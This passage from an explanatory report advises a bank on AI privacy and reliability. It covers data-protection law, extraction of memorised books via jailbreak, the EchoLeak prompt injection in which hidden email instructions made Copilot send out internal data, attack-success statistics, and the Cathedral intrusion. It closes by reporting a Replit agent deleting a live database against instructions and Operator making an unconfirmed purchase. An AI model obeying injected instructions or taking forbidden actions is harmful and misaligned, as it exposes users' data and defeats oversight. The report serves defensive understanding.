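The opinion also covers *legitimate interests*, the lawful basis that developers often claim for training. The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned.

The part on models that someone else trained unlawfully matters most to the bank. The board expects a deployer to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law, for instance by checking whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the developer did, the deployer's use may be unlawful too, unless the model is truly anonymous. The bank can't inspect the training data, so it has to rely on the developer's documents and on public rulings.

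In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and would allow some leftover sensitive data to remain in training sets and models under certain conditions. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. These changes would help developers more than the bank, because the balancing test would still apply and the bank can identify its customer, so the customer's data would still count as personal.

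### Health data in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It would not normally cover a bank that learned about a customer's cancer from a letter she wrote. But her hospital would need a *business associate agreement* before putting the same facts into an AI assistant. This is a contract in which the AI provider accepts duties to protect patient data.

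OpenAI and Anthropic both offer these agreements, but they don't cover every feature. OpenAI's excludes web search with live internet access, and Anthropic's excludes Claude Code. Anthropic's customers must also keep patient data out of the templates that define an answer's format, because Anthropic caches these templates without the same protections.

Zero retention also doesn't guarantee HIPAA coverage. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages can qualify for zero retention but falls outside the company's HIPAA agreement. Anthropic's interface rejects many uncovered requests from HIPAA customers but accepts some, including those that use its browser tool, so a hospital can't assume that a request was covered just because it was accepted.

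### Whether AI conversations are privileged

Bank employees may ask a model about a dispute with a customer, and the customer's lawyers may later demand a record of the conversation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected documents that a fraud defendant had created with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and that the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff suggested that he might have ruled differently if they had.

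That same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a plaintiff representing herself did not have to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. A litigant usually loses work-product protection by giving the material to an opponent. The judge reasoned that using ChatGPT did not amount to this because ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had a lawyer but acted on his own, while Warner was preparing her own case. Neither decision binds other courts, and neither involved a company with a confidential business account. Such an account should strengthen a claim of confidentiality, but it won't make an employee's private research legal advice.

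### Court orders and break-ins

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had erased. The Times wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises, but the district judge left it in place. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025.

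The order covered API customers on ordinary terms, so a bank with no part in the lawsuit could have had its 30-day logs kept for months. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that the order did not affect zero-retention customers because it had never had their data. This is the best practical argument for zero retention, since a court can't order a company to preserve text that it no longer has. The argument is less clear for the newer systems, which keep logs on the customer's own servers, because by August 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a party suing the AI company could obtain those logs.

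Intruders could also reach data held by a model's provider. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Its researchers were working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws.

The 12 hours cover only the successful phase, as Le Monde Informatique points out in *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days trying to break into its own software, without success. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has named the vendors or the specific flaws.

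According to the Washington Post, Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. Press accounts of Cathedral's draft do not mention customer conversations, so the two sides do not appear to disagree about whether those were reached, which is what matters most to a bank.

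Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its data access to the absolute minimum, and that weaknesses in ordinary business software should be a "wake-up call" for every American company. Both have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data.

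The Post also asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the affair, Stamos said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought the risk from connected outside software was a hard problem that companies share, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

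## How can a deployed system disclose private data?

An AI system can disclose private data in an answer or an action, even without a break-in. The bank's assistant might reproduce text from its model's training data, retrieve files that its user shouldn't see, share accurate information with the wrong person, or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email. These leaks have different causes, so a fix for one may not prevent another.

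### Text memorised in training

During training, a model adjusts its weights to get better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It learns only general patterns from most text, but sometimes it comes to give a particular passage a very high probability. It has then *memorised* the passage, and someone who types the opening words may get the rest back, which researchers call *extraction*. The usual test, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data.

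In 2023, researchers got an early version of ChatGPT to output training text word for word with simple, repetitive prompts. Developers have since added safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these worked on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused, the book ended or the budget ran out. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

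Researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

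The bank should not read 95.8% as the risk to its own data, because a famous novel appears on the internet many times and a customer's letter to her bank does not appear there at all. Providers also promise that, by default, they will not train on business customers' data. The risk is more serious if the bank *fine-tunes* a model, which means training it further on the bank's own letters. The model could memorise a small set of letters, which training may repeat several times.

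One way to measure this is counterfactual memorisation, which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines by comparing models that saw a text *x* in training with models that did not. If *M* measures how well a model does on *x*, then

memorisation of *x* = (average *M* with *x* in the training data) − (average *M* without it).

A stock phrase such as "thank you for your letter" would score near zero because any model could guess it, while a customer's name next to her diagnosis could score much higher. A simpler test that only checks whether the model reproduces text can mislead the bank, because the model can copy text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that capable models sometimes reproduced text they had never trained on at essentially the same rate as training text. The bank should therefore also test its fine-tuned model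 on letters kept out of the training data.

Newer models still memorise training data. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, a November 2026 test by a software-security company, excluded 63 of the model's solutions to coding problems because the model had recalled the real fix from training. The surest protection is to keep private data out of training and let the assistant look it up when needed.

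### Files the user should not see

A different risk comes from *retrieval*, in which software searches the company's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails and files its user can open, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

This is only as safe as the company's file permissions, which may be looser than anyone intended. Suppose a manager at the bank once shared a folder of salary reviews with all staff by mistake, and nobody noticed because nobody knew to look there. An employee who now asks the assistant what branch managers earn may get a list with names, even though neither she nor the assistant has bypassed any control.

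The danger is greater if the bank connects its assistant through a single account that can read everything, and relies on written instructions to tell the model who may see what. Nothing else then prevents the model from showing a customer's records to the wrong person. It is safer for the search software to check the user's permissions before it passes anything to the model, because the model can't reveal data it hasn't received. On the bank's website, the software would fetch only the records of the customer who has logged in.

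Even when the user is allowed to open every file, an assistant that retrieves more of them can be more likely to disclose private data. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to write a message and gave it between one and 12 sensitive items, along with an equal number of items that the recipient needed. As the numbers rose, GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in more cases and passed on a smaller share of what the recipient needed. An assistant that searches too widely may therefore be less useful as well as less private.

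### True information, wrong recipient

Sharing information can be inappropriate even when permissions allow it. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, as *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. The bank's customer mentioned her cancer to explain two missed payments. An employee may tell the colleague who handles hardship cases about it, but not the team that sells life insurance, even though both work for the bank.

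The theory describes each flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Fu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, used it to build 125 fictional workplace cases. In each, an agent searched simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, then wrote to a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone elsewhere in the organisation or an outsider. The standard version of a case had four facts the recipient needed and four the agent was meant to withhold, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept.

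Another AI model judged which facts each message disclosed, and agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. The results for five of the nine models show how privacy and usefulness can conflict:

| Model | Cases with at least one leak | Sensitive facts disclosed | Necessary facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
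| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, but it left out almost half of the facts recipients needed. Across all the models and types of recipient, conveying more of the necessary facts correlated with disclosing more of the sensitive ones (coefficient 0.40). When GPT-5 leaked anything, it disclosed about 1.6 of the four sensitive facts on average.

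GPT-5 leaked more sensitive material when the user gave ordinary instructions, stressing that the task was important and asking for a thorough answer. When the user also listed relevant sources without checking them for sensitive material, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and GPT-5 conveyed fewer of the necessary facts.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But a bank can't assume that a more capable model will leak less. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more of the necessary facts but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes kept a secret only because they failed to detect it. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason helped only slightly.

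### Instructions planted by outsiders

The leaks described so far need no attacker, but an outsider can also cause one deliberately through prompt injection. The attack works because the bank's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved emails reach the model as one long text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts are commands. Programmers can't separate commands from data in ordinary language as strictly as they can in a database.

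An attacker can use a prompt injection to steal data if the system reads text from outsiders, has access to private information and can send information out. An assistant that answers the bank's email meets all three conditions. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every vulnerable agent that summarised it.

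Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email that looked like normal business but contained hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions could make Copilot send internal data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Microsoft's existing filters did not stop the attack.

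Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in commercial use, but researchers did this to demonstrate the flaw.

Known prompt injection incidents were still limited in August 2026, according to Coker (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Even so, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, kept prompt injection at the top of its list for language models. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents with prompt injection.

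The best models now resist most known attacks. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the security company Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, including theft of private data and unintended payments. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic's models ran without their prompt-injection filters, while the others may have had some protection.

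Low rates still matter when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because an email that fails in one inbox will probably fail in similar ones. But an attacker can also learn from failures and try something new.

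Gray Swan tested this by training an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and giving it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, compared with seven against Sonnet 5, a lower-tier Anthropic model. Fable 5.1's excellent score on known attacks therefore did not carry over to an attacker that had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get such practice, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

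Results also depend on the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's July tests of agents that use a web browser, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported this result but also cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes.

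A buyer can't easily compare these figures with other developers' because four leading developers disclosed their results in different ways, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. Standard tests also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, so it had trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells services for managing AI risk, so it benefits from such findings.

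### What the defences cost

Narrow permissions are the most dependable defence, because an assistant that can't open the salary reviews can't disclose them, however an attacker words an email. But the assistant will sometimes be unable to open a document it needs, and someone has to sort out the permissions on years of old folders. Permissions also don't prevent poor judgement about what to share. In the *CI-Work* cases, the user had legitimate access to all the sensitive facts, so an access check would not have prevented any of the leaks.

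The bank can limit the assistant's actions as well as its access to data. For example, it could let the assistant draft emails but not send them, or let it send them only to the address on the customer's file. This would make it much harder for an attacker to get data out, but the assistant could no longer email a customer's solicitor by itself.

A company can also separate untrusted text from other data. The software might label an outside email as text that may contain instructions the model shouldn't follow, but this works only if the model doesn't follow them. A stricter method is to keep outside emails away from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages after EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then ignore relevant information. A bank that answers customers' emails can't leave them out. It could have one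 model read each email without access to any accounts and pass on only a category, such as "missed payment", but the second model would then lack the details needed for a good reply.

Filters can check both the text entering a model and the text leaving it. Anthropic's filters on incoming text reduced the number of coding scenarios in which an automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 31 to 18, still almost half of those tested. The perfect result in the browser tests came from combining such filters with a second program that blocked dangerous actions. Outgoing filters can miss unfamiliar forms of a leak, as EchoLeak demonstrated, and they can block legitimate answers. For example, a filter that removes every account number would also stop the assistant from confirming a customer's own number to them. It is much harder for a program to decide whether a particular recipient should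 have an account number than to recognise one.

Fu and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5 to protect sensitive information reduced leaks but did not eliminate them, and made the agent convey fewer necessary facts. With a general instruction to withhold sensitive information, it leaked in 21.3% of cases, down from 27.8%, and conveyed 81.0% of necessary facts, down from 93.0%. Telling it to consider the sender, the recipient and each fact in turn worked slightly better overall, with leaks in 22.1% of cases and 84.9% of necessary facts conveyed.

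Human approval can catch a leak before data leaves the company if the reviewer sees the recipient and the full content. But spending 30 seconds checking each of the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations would take 833 hours a month. The bank could require approval only for risky actions, such as sending account records to a new address, but it would have to identify those actions correctly. Requiring approval for outgoing emails would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left when Copilot displayed its answer. Neither the *CI-Work* tests nor Anthropic's injection tests measured how many bad messages a human reviewer would catch.

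### Employees who use their own AI tools

These defences apply only to systems the bank controls. An employee who pastes the customer's letter into a personal chatbot account bypasses the bank's permissions and filters, and probably its contract with the provider. Security specialists call this *shadow AI*.

It appears to be common for employees to share sensitive work information with AI tools, although most of the figures come from companies that sell related products. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, and CybSafe, which sells security software, surveyed 6,500 people in seven countries. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43% said they had shared such information without their employer's knowledge. Of those who used AI, 58% had received no training on its security or privacy risks.

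Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations for a 2026 report and found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, reported in its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* that a third of employees used AI tools through personal accounts and that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data. The second figure includes approved use.

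Even when a company approves a tool, employees may not use the protected version. In a survey of 2,000 people by BlackFog (2026), which sells software to prevent data theft, 34% admitted to using free versions of tools that their company had approved. *Shadow AI Threats Grow*, which gives more results from BlackFog's research, reports that a third of employees had put research or data sets into unapproved tools, and more than a quarter had entered employee data such as names, pay or performance. Senior people were the most willing to take the risk. Among presidents and top executives, 69% thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

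IBM, which sells security services, has linked shadow AI to an extra $670,000 in the average cost of a data breach, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Shadow AI may not have caused the whole difference, since a company that can't control its employees' AI tools may have other security weaknesses.

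## How consistently do current systems perform the same task?

A bank that has protected its customers' data still needs its assistant to answer them correctly and consistently. Suppose the assistant refunds a late fee for one customer, then refuses a refund to another whose account looks the same. The second customer has a fair complaint, and the bank can't predict what the assistant will tell a third.

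An average success rate does not reveal this fault. An assistant that handles 90% of requests correctly might always fail on the same few kinds of request, which the bank could send to its staff. Or it might fail at random on any request, which would be much harder for the bank to deal with.

To measure reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers care about how a machine fails as well as how often. They divide reliability into four dimensions. *Consistency* means the agent behaves the same way each time it gets the same task. *Robustness* means it copes when a customer words a request differently or a tool stops working. *Predictability* means its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. *Safety*, which has a narrower meaning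 here than usual, means the agent rarely breaks its operating rules and does little damage when it does. The framework leaves out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will face or what conditions it will work in. They offer twelve measurements as a stopgap.

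### The arithmetic of repeated success

To measure *outcome consistency*, testers run each task several times and record *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>.

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds at it or always fails. It scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64 if the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and 0 if the agent succeeds in half of them. Two agents with the same 60% accuracy can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04.

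A success rate of 90% also sounds better than it is when a company needs success every time. If runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43.

The same calculation applies to a job with eight steps that must all succeed. To have a 90% chance of completing the job, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 98.7% of the time. A developer who instead counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds would report a success rate of almost exactly 100% for the same agent.

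Real runs are not fully independent, because some tasks are harder than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%, and its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task. This helps a company that can find out which tasks always fail, because it can avoid giving them to the agent.

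### Scores for confidence and damage

A bank might let its assistant act alone when it is confident and pass doubtful cases to staff. For this to work, the confidence has to mean something. To score calibration, testers sort an agent's *N* results into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its actual success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *N*) × |success rate<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|,

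where *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of results in group *b*. Suppose an agent is 90% confident about 60 tasks and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident about 40 others and gets half right. Its score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.84.

An agent can be well calibrated without helping the bank choose which cases to check. If it succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure.

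The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the consequences are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 5% of tasks scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.9875. An agent that does something highly damaging in 1.25% of tasks gets the same score, although any bank would prefer the first agent. The frequency and severity of violations are therefore more useful to a buyer as separate figures than as a combined score. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

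### Fifteen models, five runs each

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench ("tau-bench") simulates customer service, which is much closer to what the bank wants done. The agent talks to a simulated airline customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or issues refunds under a written policy.

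Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. This made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Results still varied, because tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers can change a word, and everything after it. The team then repeated the tasks with altered conditions:

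- five rewordings of each request, with the typos and abbreviations of real users;
- simulated faults in the agent's tools, such as timeouts and error messages;
- changes of format, such as a renamed database field or a different style of date.

After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, read the transcript for broken rules.

The results differed between the two sets of tasks:

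| Measure | τ-bench (customer service) | GAIA (open-ended research) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability over 24 months | Moderate gains | Barely any gain |
| Reworded requests | Little loss for most leading models | Large drops for several models |
| Calibration | Severe overconfidence, with modest improvement in newer Claude models | Noticeably better |
| Using confidence to pick out failures | No better than chance for most models | Modest ability in most models, but little progress |

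Overall, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A bank should put more weight on the τ-bench column, where the gains were larger. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of tools and actions makes consistent behaviour easier. A reworded refund request still leads to one of a few possible actions, whereas a reworded research question can lead an agent to different websites.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Bigger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their costs also varied, especially on the GAIA benchmark, so a company might pay quite different amounts for the same job.

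Recent leading models committed far fewer rule violations, and most of those were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This would be a problem for a bank, and staff could easily miss a plausible but wrong figure in an otherwise polite and correct conversation.

Most models also scored near the maximum for coping with faulty tools, but the test may have been too gentle compared with real outages, which can take down a bank's systems for an hour at a time. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, then gave each faulty call up to three chances to recover, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran as the published code describes, all three recoveries failed for 10.5% of faulty calls, so an agent saw an error in about 2% of its calls.

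The customer-service results also rest on only 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, was older and weaker than many of the models it judged. The team tried only one *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it) per benchmark, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. According to *HAL*, a Princeton University leaderboard for agents that the same group runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on a separate benchmark after researchers used a new scaffold and fixed some grading errors that they declared the benchmark solved.

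### Whether better models will fix the problem

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a capable enough model would be reliable, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

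The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for outcome consistency. If average accuracy *a* is above one half, the formula guarantees a score of at least (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. This minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Better models therefore do produce more consistent outcomes on routine work that they nearly always get right.

But a high test score does not guarantee the same accuracy when customers use their own words, and accuracy does not measure how much damage the remaining errors do. At 99% accuracy, the bank's assistant would mishandle 1,000 of its 100,000 conversations a month. The bank could tolerate those errors if they were all misspelt names, but not if they were payments to the wrong account.

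Models released since the Princeton study are more capable, but not yet dependable at every kind of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six of them on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test measured quality more than consistency, and a research organisation's work differs from a bank's.

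### Time horizons at stricter success rates

METR measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now doubling about every 3.6 months.

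This is very fast progress, but a business rarely wants a system that succeeds only half the time. The horizon is shorter at stricter success rates. GPT-5's horizon at release was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The ratio may differ for newer models. Even at 80% success, the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations would include 20,000 failures.

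METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at such high success rates to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends have been very similar. If so, dependable performance on short tasks should also improve quickly, but from a much lower starting point.

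The speed at which horizons are growing is better established than their exact length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few very long tasks and that researchers had often guessed how long people would take to do them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

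A statistical problem matters more to the bank, since most of its requests would take an employee minutes rather than hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human times with difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The relationship was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was not much harder for AI than a three-minute one. Within that range, the time a job takes an employee is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

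METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clearer instructions than most work, and a computer can check the answers. Models did worse on new tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a distressed customer deserves an exception to the rules is more like these judgement tasks than like fixing a program.

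### How often models state falsehoods

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including made-up facts and the work of checking for them.

A model's rate of false statements is hard to interpret without knowing how often it declined to answer. In an invented example, one assistant answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 70, gets 66 right and says it doesn't know the other 30. The first gives more correct answers, but 20% of its answers to customers are false, compared with about 6% for the second. A bank would probably choose the second and have its staff answer the remaining 30.

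Many tests would score the first assistant higher. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know", a model with even a 10% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. OpenAI has argued that this is why models still make things up. In September 2025, a researcher in the group at Princeton University checked whether OpenAI's own models had started to guess less. On a test of web searches, GPT-5 guessed less often than its predecessor o3, and a larger share of its answers were correct. The bank could not use this comparison to estimate its losses from a current model, because both models are now old and the rate of wrong answers would be different for questions about the bank's own fees.

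### Agents at work

Developers have some of the best evidence on how agents perform in real jobs, because their staff use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines the company's internal use of coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An average across these jobs would be a poor guide to performance on any one of them, even at the company that built the agents.

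Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. This implies that agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

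These are a commentator's estimates, and the method of comparison may account for part of the gap. Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, which adds error. Employees may also give agents jobs that nobody could complete as described, while benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. A 33-fold gap is still too large to ignore, and a company that plans its staffing around a benchmark horizon could greatly overestimate what agents can do.

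### A deleted database and an unauthorised purchase

In 2025, an AI coding assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade this. That year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without the user's confirmation. Neither case involved an attacker, and both agents were technically able to take an action that only an instruction or a confirmation step was supposed to prevent.

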